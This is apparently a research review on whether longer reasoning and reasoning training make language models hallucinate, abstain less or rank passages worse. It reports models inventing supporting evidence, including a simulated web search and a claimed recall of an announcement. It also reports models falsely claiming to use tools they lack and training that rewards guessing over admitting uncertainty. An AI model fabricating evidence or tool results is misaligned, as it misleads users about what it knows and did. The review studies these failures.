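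Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on FRAMES. When its thinking budget rose from 256 to 512 tokens, 71.5% of the errors that disappeared were replaced by correct answers. In one example, the model had the necessary facts but needed more tokens to combine them. The question asked who would have been Prime Minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, the model stopped after working out that she would have been born in 1958, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it also worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968, listed the prime ministers of the 1960s and correctly chose Harold Wilson.

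### How a guess gathers support

Zhao and colleagues examined the traces of gpt-oss-20b to see why a model that had sensibly declined a question would answer it after more thought. In one example, they asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association for artificial intelligence research. At low effort, the model considered several years between 2009 and 2014, noted that it was uncertain and abstained.

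At high effort, the model suggested 2008, then 2004, then 2005 as the year of his AAAI fellowship. It claimed to "recall" reading an announcement from 2005, guessed that his CV might list the award under that year, and finally cited AAAI's online list of fellows, which it could not open. By then it was "fairly sure" and answered 2005, but the correct year is 1993. Early in the trace, it had also stated that the fellowships began in 2001, which ruled out the correct answer before it had really begun looking for support.

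Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. An even clearer example appears in a summary of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning about a question that asked for the amount of a bail bond in Florida in 2006. With a budget of 256 tokens, the model ran out of tokens and abstained. With 512, it answered $2 million, but the bond was $3,000. The model had no search tool, so the web search in its reasoning was simulated. It found that CNN, *The New York Times* and court summaries all agreed on $2 million, in effect validating its answer with invented evidence.

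A model that thinks longer can find the correct line of reasoning and then reject it. One FRAMES question asked for the main villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* had released ten years earlier. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b dated *Wonderlands* to 2024, which led it to the wrong earlier game. Late in the trace it considered the correct year, 2022, which would have led it to *Borderlands 2*. It rejected that date and returned to its first answer, for which it had already written several supposed confirmations.

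Zhao and colleagues measured where the model's final wrong answer first appeared in each trace. On SimpleQA, this was 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%. At high effort, the wrong answer also recurred more often, frequently with made-up details.

A larger share of the longer traces came after the first mention of the wrong answer, but the model didn't necessarily settle on an answer sooner. Its traces grew more than eightfold, so 17% of a long trace is usually more text than 46% of a short one. The larger share fits the idea that the model rehearses its guess, but the measurement covers only wrong answers, and correct ones may recur just as often. A direct test would remove the invented support from a trace and check whether the model then abstains.

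### A limit on what thinking alone can add

Zhao and colleagues also proved a limit on closed-book thinking about *arbitrary facts*, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts. In the simplest version, a question has m equally likely answers, and knowing the answers to other questions doesn't help answer it.

The proof follows information about the true answer through four stages:

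truth (A) → trained model (M) → transcript (T) → final answer (R)

Training may have put some information about the truth into the model's weights. The transcript is everything the model then produces about the question, in one long trace or many separate samples. Each query depends only on the question and the transcript so far, and each response is a random draw from the fixed model, so the truth can influence the transcript only through the model. The final answer depends only on the question, the transcript, and some randomness unrelated to the truth.

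Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. A standard result, the data-processing inequality, holds that it cannot increase along such a chain:

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

So the final answer cannot carry more information about the truth than the weights did, however long the model thinks. Fano's inequality, another standard result, turns this into a limit on accuracy. With information measured in bits,

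chance of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m

A birthday has 365 possible dates, so log₂ m is about 8.5. If the weights contain no information about the date, the formula limits the chance of a right answer to at most 1/8.5, or about 12%. If they contain only the birth month, which is about 3.6 bits, the limit rises to 4.6/8.5, or 54%. The true chances are far lower, at 1 in 365 and about 1 in 30. The formula proves that a limit exists, but it is much too loose to predict a model's score.

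Since accuracy has a ceiling, attempting more questions must eventually produce more errors. The hallucination ratio is at least the share of questions attempted minus the accuracy ceiling. For birthdays that the model knows nothing about, the ceiling is 12%, so a model that attempts 30% of the questions gets at least 18% of all questions wrong, and one that attempts 90% gets at least 78% wrong. The experiments, rather than the proof, show whether longer thinking makes a model attempt more questions.

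The theorem also can't rule out gains where the model has encoded a fact but fails to use it. Zhao and colleagues call such questions *compute-limited*, and call questions *information-limited* when the weights contain too little information to answer them. The same limit applies whether or not the model thinks before answering. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA doubled with thinking on, so it must have been well below that limit without thinking. It may be below the limit even with thinking, since Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 had encoded some facts that it still could not reliably recall.

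The theorem alone therefore does not explain the flat accuracy curves. Zhao and colleagues do not estimate I(A; M) for any real model, and a curve could flatten because the model lacks the facts or because more thinking no longer helps it recall the facts it has. Many benchmark questions also combine recall with reasoning, and the proof covers only the recall of arbitrary facts.

### More thinking with a search tool

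A search engine lets information about the truth enter the transcript from outside the model. The limit is then the information in the weights and search results combined, and extra computation may help the model get closer to it.

Zhao and colleagues tested longer thinking in GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of obscure questions with several interlocking clues. In one, the model must name a film discussed in a 2023 article whose author shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal. With a search tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the hallucination ratio from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, the model used nearly twenty times as many reasoning tokens at the highest setting as at the lowest, but its accuracy stayed the same and its hallucination ratio rose by more than 10 percentage points.

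With search, correct answers rose by 11.8 points and wrong answers fell by 8.6. The drop in errors did not come from greater caution, since the share of questions left unanswered fell slightly, from 42.2% to 39.0%. None of the closed-book results on SimpleQA shows this pattern.

However, a model that thinks longer with a search tool can also search more. It may have improved because it found more documents, because it reasoned better about the ones it had, or both. A system that retrieves documents only once, before the model reasons about them, might gain less from longer thinking. The result also covers only one model and one kind of question.

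### Switching thinking on and extending it

Some studies report that reasoning reduces false answers, which seems to contradict these findings. Part of the disagreement arises because going from no thinking to some thinking has very different effects from going from some to more. Zhao and colleagues also measured the effect of turning thinking on, using a low effort level or a small budget. These are their SimpleQA results in percent, with abstentions calculated from the other two figures.

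| Model | Thinking off: correct / wrong / abstained | Thinking on: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 / 24.5 / 55.4 | 41.4 / 14.9 / 43.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 / 82.4 / 2.6 | 22.1 / 40.6 / 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 / 29.1 / 58.3 | 22.4 / 48.1 / 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 / 37.5 / 39.5 | 25.9 / 46.3 / 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 / 77.1 / 19.1 | 3.3 / 30.0 / 66.7 |

GPT-5 gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones after an average of only 477 reasoning tokens. GPT-5 mini's errors fell by about 42 points, mostly because it abstained more often. When its thinking then grew from about 300 tokens to 3,300, its errors rose again by more than 15 points. A study of this model would therefore find that thinking halves false answers if it compared only "off" with "low", but that thinking adds them if it compared only "low" with "high".

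Even the first step doesn't help every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more accurate but also gave many more wrong answers, while Qwen3-8B became more cautious but gave no more correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4's figures are harder to interpret because it was prompted to use all of its thinking tokens when thinking was on. The accuracy gains were usually larger on FRAMES, as one would expect if thinking helps models link several facts. GPT-5's accuracy there rose from 14.6% to 64.9%.

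The evidence for thinking in medicine mostly concerns this first step. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on seven tasks and found that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. That figure measures how often reasoning helped, not how much, and it doesn't show whether a longer chain would have helped more than a short one.

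The medical tasks depend more on reasoning than SimpleQA does. Kim and colleagues count any misleading medical content as a hallucination, including a wrong inference from correct facts. They attribute 64–72% of the remaining errors to failures of reasoning and a smaller share to missing knowledge. Many of these tasks are compute-limited in Zhao and colleagues' terms, so the two sets of results are compatible.

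*Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas, 2025; since renamed *Follow the Path*) looks like a more direct contradiction. Its first version reported that extra test-time compute improved factual accuracy by 2–8%, with noticeable gains in smaller models, although the benefit of longer traces levelled off after about 2,048 tokens. The researchers had first trained ordinary models on several thousand reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For some of these traces, they had given QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 chains of linked facts from a database, leading from the question to the answer.

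This training changed the models' weights, so comparing a trained model with its original doesn't isolate the effect of longer thinking. The single-answer results are also mixed. After training on the fact-based traces, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 13.5% to 20.9% on ComplexWebQuestions, a multi-hop set that also supplied the training questions. The 32-billion-parameter model improved less on that set, from 42.8% to 47.7%, and fell from 8.7% to 7.8% on SimpleQA.

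The 2026 version puts more emphasis on a gain of 6–14 points in pass@16. All these figures measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether false answers rose or fell. On SimpleQA, the one question set that both papers used, the single-answer results give little reason to expect a large gain from reasoning, so the papers' actual disagreement is small. Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas found their clearest gains on complex questions and in small models, but even there the benefit of longer reasoning was limited.

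### Distraction by irrelevant material

Longer thinking can also lower accuracy when the prompt contains everything the model needs. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had two items, such as an apple and an orange, added up to five irrelevant snippets of probability or computer code, and asked how many fruits there were. The correct answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no thinking, but longer thinking reduced its accuracy to 85–90% with the probability snippets and about 80% with the code. In the traces, models consider the simple answer and then return to the distractors, apparently to use everything in the prompt.

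Models differed a great deal. OpenAI's o3 mostly resisted the probability snippets, and asking it for more effort made it better at ignoring the code. In another test, Gema and colleagues asked models to predict grades from a list of features, some of them misleading. When they thought longer, some models moved from sensible predictions to relying on features that looked plausible but had little to do with grades. Including a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

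The results here also depend on how the researchers measured length. In one set-up, they requested different amounts of thinking. In the other, they let the model choose, took five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The most striking result came from the second set-up, where DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. But a trace may be long because the model is already confused, and accuracy did not fall this way when the researchers set the amount of thinking. On logic puzzles, o3-mini did better when they requested more thinking, but when it chose the amount itself, its longer answers were less accurate than its shorter ones.

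Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to provoke failures, and they found no decline on several standard arithmetic sets. The distractors still matter for retrieval because searches often return passages only loosely related to the question, like the Danube guide in the Kafka example. A model that thinks longer about such passages has more opportunities to treat them as relevant.

*Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies* (2026) tested models on medical questions with wrong hints added to the prompts, some of them attributed to physicians. A suitable amount of test-time compute made the models more robust, but they still readily gave up correct reasoning when the wrong hint was attributed to an expert.

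### One long trace or several short ones

A system can also use extra computation in parallel, by sampling several independent answers and taking the most common one. Zhao and colleagues tried this with five models and up to fifteen samples per question on SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric. Accuracy again barely changed. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gained most consistently, improved by only 4 points on SimpleQA with fifteen times the computation.

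The hallucination ratio, however, fell for all five models, by about 5 points for o3-mini, 8 for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. For GPT-5 mini, fifteen low-effort traces on SimpleQA total about 4,400 tokens, not much more than the 3,300 of a single high-effort trace. Using the tokens for separate samples reduced false answers, whereas a single long trace increased them.

Most of the avoided errors again became abstentions (73.9% for GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA and 96.7% for Qwen3-8B). Voting probably favours abstention because wrong guesses tend to differ from one another. For example, if six of fifteen samples decline to answer and the other nine split four, three and two between three wrong years, "I don't know" wins the vote, even though a single sample would give a wrong year 60% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash differed on FACTS Parametric, where two thirds of its avoided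 errors became correct answers.

Majority voting fails when the right answer is rare among the samples. In the first version of Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas's paper, the chance that at least one sample was right kept rising as they drew more, but the accuracy of the majority vote peaked at around two samples. Drawing more samples often produces the right answer without giving the system a way of selecting it.

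Longer reasoning helps more on tasks that require more working out. The medical scaling study found that parallel samples beat longer sequential reasoning on easier tasks, while hard tasks needed longer reasoning or larger budgets. Its easiest text set, PubMedQA, supplies a research abstract and asks for "yes", "no" or "maybe". Its hardest sets are ten-option expert exam questions and clinical calculations from a patient's notes. Reasoning models gained substantially from larger budgets on the complex tasks, whereas models without reasoning training often stopped before 500 tokens regardless of budget.

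Neither comparison covers closed-book multi-hop questions such as those in FRAMES, where a long trace could help link the facts and a vote could help discard a bad guess. The medical tests also give no credit for abstaining, so a strategy that does best on them could still produce more false answers in a system that can decline to answer.

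## Whether training models to reason makes them guess more

A model may guess more because it thinks longer about a question or because training has changed its weights. The experiments so far have mostly varied how long already trained models think. Isolating the effect of training requires comparing a model before and after training, or comparing copies of the same model trained in different ways.

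OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models gave an early sign in April 2025 that training might matter. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), a report on the models' safety tests, compares them with OpenAI's older reasoning model o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two, assuming that the first two are shares of all questions.

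| | Correct | Wrong | Not answered | Correct when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| PersonQA: o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| PersonQA: o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |
| SimpleQA: o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 52% |
| SimpleQA: o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| SimpleQA: o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 20% |

On PersonQA, o3 gave twice as many wrong answers as o1, but also more correct ones. The share of questions it answered was 29 percentage points higher, with correct answers accounting for 12 points and wrong answers for 17. OpenAI also observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and called for more research into the cause. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less.

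These figures are out of date, and they were never good evidence about the effects of reasoning training. OpenAI had already trained o1 to reason through reinforcement learning, and the comparison includes no model without such training. The three models may also differ in size, training data and other respects.

### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues proposed a more general cause in 2025. They argued that training and benchmarks reward correct answers but give no credit for admitting uncertainty. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, even guessing a stranger's birthday, which scores 1/365 of a point on average, is better than abstaining.

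Reinforcement learning can train a model to follow this incentive. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to a question and compares each reward with the group's average. Responses above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, with one correct answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions. The table shows each response's reward minus the average, before the method rescales it.

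| Response | Wrong answers score 0 | Wrong answers score −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.875 | +1.5 |
| Wrong | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| "I don't know" | −0.125 | +0.5 |

Training with the usual reward discourages abstaining exactly as much as answering falsely, whereas adding a penalty for wrong answers encourages abstaining in this case. If all eight attempts fail under the usual reward, every response scores zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so it doesn't learn to abstain on the questions where abstaining would help most.

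This argument applies to any training that rewards only correct answers, whether or not the model reasons first. Reasoning might strengthen the effect by making guesses succeed more often during training, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 questions that they should not answer definitively. Some rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Others leave out essential information. For example, "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" doesn't give the dog's weight. The researchers also made new versions of mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. Their main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Asking for the missing detail or pointing out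 the false premise also counted as abstaining.

The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1 abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were made from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B respectively. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, which their reasoning training had emphasised, and they often invented information that the question lacked. In a pipeline, this could happen when the evidence filter drops the passage containing the answer.

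Comparing versions of the same starting model removes many of the differences that confuse the comparison of o1 and o3. But the reasoning versions thought for up to 4,000 tokens before answering, so this comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of thinking. Both reasoning versions also learned by imitating written reasoning, not through the rewards described above, although they may have copied a habit of guessing from a teacher model that learned it through those rewards.

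Kirichenko and colleagues varied only the length of s1.1's reasoning, cutting it off at 512 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy on answerable problems rose with length, but abstention did not improve on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. The distilled DeepSeek model showed the same trend, while results for o1 were mixed. Longer thinking may therefore explain part of the 24% drop, but these tests don't show how much.

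The cleanest test of reinforcement learning in *AbstentionBench* uses Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. In the first two stages, the models learned from example responses and then from preferences between responses, and abstention improved in most categories, though not on questions with missing context. Abstention fell after the last stage, which was reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions whose results a program can check. Each copy continues from the one before, so the drop came from that last stage. But Tülu 3 doesn't write the long traces of a reasoning model, so the result is evidence about rewarding correct answers more than about long reasoning.

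*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* by Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) also found weaker abstention in reasoning models. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), which cites that paper, adds that reasoning models can internally detect, to some extent, whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. Similarly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning traces often expressed uncertainty before a definite final answer. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models, without making them much more likely to decline answerable questions. At least some of the failure therefore comes from how models respond to uncertainty, which should be easier to fix than an inability to detect that a question is unanswerable.

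### Tools that do not exist

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests reasoning during training more directly. It studies invented tool use, such as a model claiming to have looked up the time in a town when it has no clock or search tool. This matters for agentic search, where a model could invent both a search and its results.

The benchmark has 296 requests for each of two tests. In the no-tool test, the user asks for something that requires a tool, often naming it, but the model has no tools. In the distractor test, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tests, the model should say that it can't do the task. Another language model judges whether the tested model invents a tool or misuses the distractor.

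Yin and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool-use tasks with GRPO, using the same data, rewards and settings. One copy had to think before using a tool, while the other used tools directly.

| Model | Invented tool use, no tool | Invented or wrong tool use, distractor | Reward on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
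| Trained to think first | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Reinforcement learning raised the no-tool rate by about 7 points without thinking and 55 with it. Because so much else was the same, this is strong evidence that learning to reason contributed to the increase in this model. But the copy trained with thinking also learned the task far better, so it may have invented more tools because it had learned more strongly to use them. Comparing the two copies at equal reward would help separate these explanations. The distractor result is even less reliable, because the prompt for reasoning models told them to think and then call a function, and calling a function is wrong in that test.

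Poorer understanding of instructions doesn't explain the change. The thinking copy's score on IFEval, a test of following simple instructions, fell only from 62.4% to 59.8%, and its score on a separate test of real tool use rose from 13.6% to 23.5%.

Tool training isn't necessary for the effect either. When Yin and colleagues trained the original model only on mathematics word problems, invented tool use rose on both tests during training. The model's internal activity also changed much more on tool requests than on mathematics, though this doesn't show that the change caused the invented tool use. The experiment separates the effect of training from other differences between models, but it doesn't include a matching copy trained on mathematics without reasoning.

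Yin and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a Qwen model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The no-tool rate was 34.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 74.3% for the distilled model. These are finished models from different companies, so they may differ in relevant ways besides reasoning.

Comparing Qwen3 with thinking on and off measures the effect of thinking without any change in training. In the no-tool test, thinking raised the rate of invented tools from 4.1% to 5.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.1% to 8.8% in the 32-billion-parameter one. That is about 4 and 11 extra failures in 296 requests, a much smaller increase than the one from training Qwen2.5 to think. The distractor rate rose more in the smaller model, from 36.2% to 56.8%. Even with thinking on, Qwen3 invented tools much less often in the no-tool test than the older Qwen2.5 did before any reasoning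 training, so a reasoning model need not have a high rate.

The problem was harder to reduce after training. Telling the thinking copy not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered its no-tool rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Yin and colleagues then trained it on pairs of responses, where the preferred response was to admit that the tool was missing or, if it was available, to call it correctly. This lowered the rate to 55.8%, but it also lowered the reward on tool-use tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. The researchers conclude that reducing these hallucinations unavoidably makes a model less useful. One method on one small model can't establish that, and the corrected model still did better on the tasks than the copy trained without thinking.

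### Results for current models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 update of the closed-book benchmark, shows much lower hallucination rates in some recent models. In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Hallucination rate and accuracy are ranked separately, but readers can work out both figures for two of the models from the net score.

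At its maximum effort setting, Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score (correct minus wrong) of 46, so it got 22% wrong. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly, was therefore 22/32, or about 69%. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply an accuracy of (0.54 + 0.11)/1.11, or about 59%.

| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Hallucination rate |
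|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |

Fable 5.1's share of correct answers was about 9 points higher than Carbon's, and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. The difference resembles the one between o3 and o1 on PersonQA, so leading models still differ greatly in how readily they guess. Argon's very low rate also comes with lower accuracy. Its net score was outside the top three, so its accuracy can't have been much above 48%.

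(A different figure for Carbon is also in circulation. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, attributes it to the same benchmark. It is close to Argon's rate and to Carbon's share of wrong answers among all questions, so it may come from confusing the models or the measures.)

Models can now combine low rates with strong general ability. Martindale (2026) reported in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* that Carbon narrowly beat Claude Opus 5.5 in benchmarks. Rankings on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index are slightly circular evidence for this combination, because the index includes AA-Omniscience among its nine tests.

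A comparison of two OpenAI models avoids this problem. On the earlier version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to give a false answer when it couldn't give the right one. With both models at maximum effort, the hallucination rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Astra was also better at difficult work in a computer terminal, scoring 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 against Sol's 40%.

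The best net score has risen quickly too. In November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Carbon scored 54 on a harder set of questions, since version 1.1 removed those that had become too easy.

These are again comparisons of finished models, so we can't tell from them which changes in training reduced the guessing. Reasoning training may still make models more likely to give false answers, while other training, perhaps with credit for abstaining, counteracts this. But Carbon and Astra show that developers can build a strong reasoning model without the very high hallucination rates of its predecessors.

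## Judging and ranking passages with a reasoning model

An evidence filter is given a question and a passage and judges whether the passage helps, so it doesn't have to recall the answer. Rerankers that reasoned about each passage separately usually ranked passages worse than rerankers trained on the same data without reasoning, even though reasoning seems well suited to the job. For example, a model that thinks about the Danube guide might notice that it connects Kafka with the river through his death, which isn't evidence of where he was born. Reasoning has done better when a model compares many passages at once, mainly on searches where relevance is hard to recognise.

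### Scoring passages, ranking lists and NDCG@10

A *pointwise* reranker judges one passage at a time. It reads the question and the passage and answers "true" for relevant or "false" for irrelevant. A bare verdict can't put passages in order, so the system uses the numbers behind it. Before a language model chooses a token, it gives every possible token a raw score, or logit. The relevance score R compares the logits of the two verdicts:

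R = exp(z_true) / (exp(z_true) + exp(z_false))

If the logits for "true" and "false" are 2 and 1, R is 0.73. If the logits are 8 and 1, R is 0.999. The model would answer "true" for both passages, but the second would rank higher. A pointwise reasoning reranker writes its trace first, and the system then reads the logits for the same two tokens.

A *listwise* reranker reads many passages together and outputs a ranking, such as "[3] > [1] > [7]". This lets it use one passage to judge another. A page about the Vltava looks irrelevant to the Kafka question without the fact that Kafka was born in Prague, which another passage may supply. But a hundred passages make a very long prompt, so many systems rank them in overlapping windows of 20, starting at the bottom of the list and moving up ten places at a time. A good passage near the bottom has to rank in the top half of each window to move into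 the next.

The usual measure of the result is NDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten places). Each passage has a relevance grade, for example from 0 to 3. A passage with grade g in position i adds

g / log₂(i + 1)

so it counts in full in first place, 63% in second and 29% in tenth. The total for the top ten is then divided by the total for the best possible order. (Some versions replace g with 2^g − 1.) Papers often multiply the result by 100.

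NDCG@10 doesn't quite match what a filter needs. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonRank*, give an example with two relevant passages among 20. NDCG@10 is 0.61 if the relevant passages rank 1st and 11th, but only 0.36 if they rank 9th and 10th. Yet a filter that keeps the top ten would lose one relevant passage in the first case and keep both in the second.

### The same training data with and without reasoning

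In *Rank1*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) argued for reasoning about each passage. They trained a pointwise reranker on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on BRIGHT, twelve sets of searches in which the relevant text may share few words with the query. In the mathematics sets, for example, the relevant text may be a theorem that helps solve the problem. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.8 on the biology questions, against 24.3 for an earlier system using GPT-4o, but the two systems differed in much more than reasoning.

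Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) removed those differences in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5 at each of three sizes on the same roughly 386,000 examples from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches. One copy learned to write R1's trace and then the verdict, while the other learned to give the verdict immediately. The researchers also tested the reasoning copy with its reasoning disabled, by filling in its trace with only a statement that it had finished thinking.

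The models reranked the top 100 passages from BM25, a standard keyword search. The table gives NDCG@10, averaged over five test sets for MS MARCO and twelve for BRIGHT.

| Test and model size | Trained without reasoning | Trained with reasoning | Trained with reasoning, then disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, 1.5B | 61.3 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| MS MARCO, 3B | 61.5 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| MS MARCO, 7B | 62.4 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
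| BRIGHT, 1.5B | 19.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| BRIGHT, 3B | 24.6 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| BRIGHT, 7B | 31.0 | 27.8 | 30.8 |

The copy trained without reasoning scored higher on every MS MARCO set at every model size. Each set has only 43 to 82 queries, so any one result could be noise, but noise is very unlikely to explain all fifteen. On BRIGHT, the results varied more by subject. Reasoning helped the two smaller models on Stack Overflow programming questions and all three on competition mathematics, although every mathematics score was below 6.

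The original search results scored 27.0 on BRIGHT, which makes the rerankers' averages look less impressive. The smaller rerankers lowered that score, and the 7B reasoning copy raised it by less than a point. The comparison is a little unfair to the rerankers because the search used queries that GPT-4 had expanded with its own reasoning, while the rerankers were given only the original questions.

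Disabling reasoning greatly lowered the smallest model's score on BRIGHT but raised the largest model's. A 7B model trained to reason ranked passages better without reasoning.

Poor verdicts might explain this, so Jedidi and colleagues also tested the 7B models as classifiers, accepting a passage if R was above 0.5. Precision is the share of accepted passages that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages that the model accepts. The table shows both, averaged over the five MS MARCO sets. Its last column covers one of those sets, from the 2019 Deep Learning track of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations.

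| 7B reranker | Precision | Recall | NDCG@10 | Scores between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without reasoning | 54.2% | 76.7% | 62.4 | 11.4% |
| Trained with reasoning | 49.3% | 77.8% | 57.4 | almost none |
| Trained with reasoning, then disabled | 45.5% | 83.0% | 58.8 | 21.4% |
| Trained with reasoning, average of eight traces | 49.5% | 80.4% | 59.2 | 20% |

Reasoning made the model accept slightly more of the relevant passages and noticeably more irrelevant ones. Disabling it lowered precision further but improved the ranking, so the accuracy of the verdicts can't fully explain the difference in ranking. Another possible explanation is that nearly every score was close to 0 or 1 after reasoning (last column).

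One of their examples is the query "how to help a jammed finger". The passage compares jammed and broken fingers and mentions in passing that a splint can treat both. In its trace, the model described the passage as "somewhat relevant", noted that it left out other treatments, and concluded that the answer was "true". This gave an R of 0.999, compared with 0.374 from the copy trained without reasoning. Accepting the passage is defensible, since it does mention a treatment, but a full guide to treating jammed fingers could hardly score higher.

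The training data probably encourage these extreme scores. If 60% of passages like this one are labeled "true", a model that must answer at once does best in training by giving "true" a probability of about 0.6. But R1's traces end in a conclusion that matches the label, so once the model has written "therefore, the answer is true", the next word is almost certain. Another trace might reach the opposite conclusion, but a single trace doesn't show how likely that is.

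Averaging R over eight traces recovers some of that uncertainty. It raised NDCG@10 by 1.8 points on MS MARCO and 2.9 on BRIGHT, but the copy trained without reasoning still scored slightly higher on BRIGHT and more than three points higher on MS MARCO. Averaging also takes 800 traces per question to rank 100 passages, while the copy trained without reasoning generates none.

### Attempts to close the gap

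The models in this experiment were small, and all their traces came from one teacher. In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with seven Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters and two sets of reasoning examples, one from DeepSeek-R1 and one from Gemini-3-Pro. They tested each model on BRIGHT and the 2019 and 2020 TREC sets.

The directly trained version beat both reasoning versions in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The exception was a 14B model on BRIGHT, which scored 22.6 when trained on R1's traces and 22.1 with direct training. The gap remained in the largest Qwen3 model, which scored 73.7 on TREC 2019 with direct training and 70.1 with R1's traces. Higher-quality traces didn't remove the gap either. People preferred Gemini's traces in 70% of 200 sampled cases, but R1's traces produced the better reranker in 14 of the 21 comparisons. A Llama model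 also did better on all three sets with direct training.

Reasoning was more useful in some models that had no training as rerankers. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on BRIGHT from 11.1 to 15.3, and the smallest Qwen3 model couldn't follow the instructions without it. Letting a small general-purpose model think may therefore help it judge passages. However, the largest Qwen3 model without reranker training did much better on TREC 2019 when it didn't think (67.7 against 58.5).

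Chen and colleagues then tried three repairs on Qwen3 models of 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, each aimed at a different suspected fault.

The reasoning models were then trained with reinforcement learning to improve their verdicts, with most of the reward given for a correct "true" or "false". After training, their classification accuracy matched or exceeded that of direct scoring in eight of nine comparisons. Their rankings also improved, but still trailed those from direct scoring in all nine, by 0.3 to 3.7 points.

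To spread out the scores, they trained models to give a grade from 0 to 4 as well as a verdict. The system divided the expected grade (the average of the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities) by 4, then averaged the result with R. This helped the reasoning models a great deal. On TREC 2019, the 14B reasoning model scored 70.7, above the original direct scorer's 69.9. But grades also helped the models that didn't reason, and when both kinds of model used them, the reasoning models were still 2 to 11 points behind on the two TREC sets.

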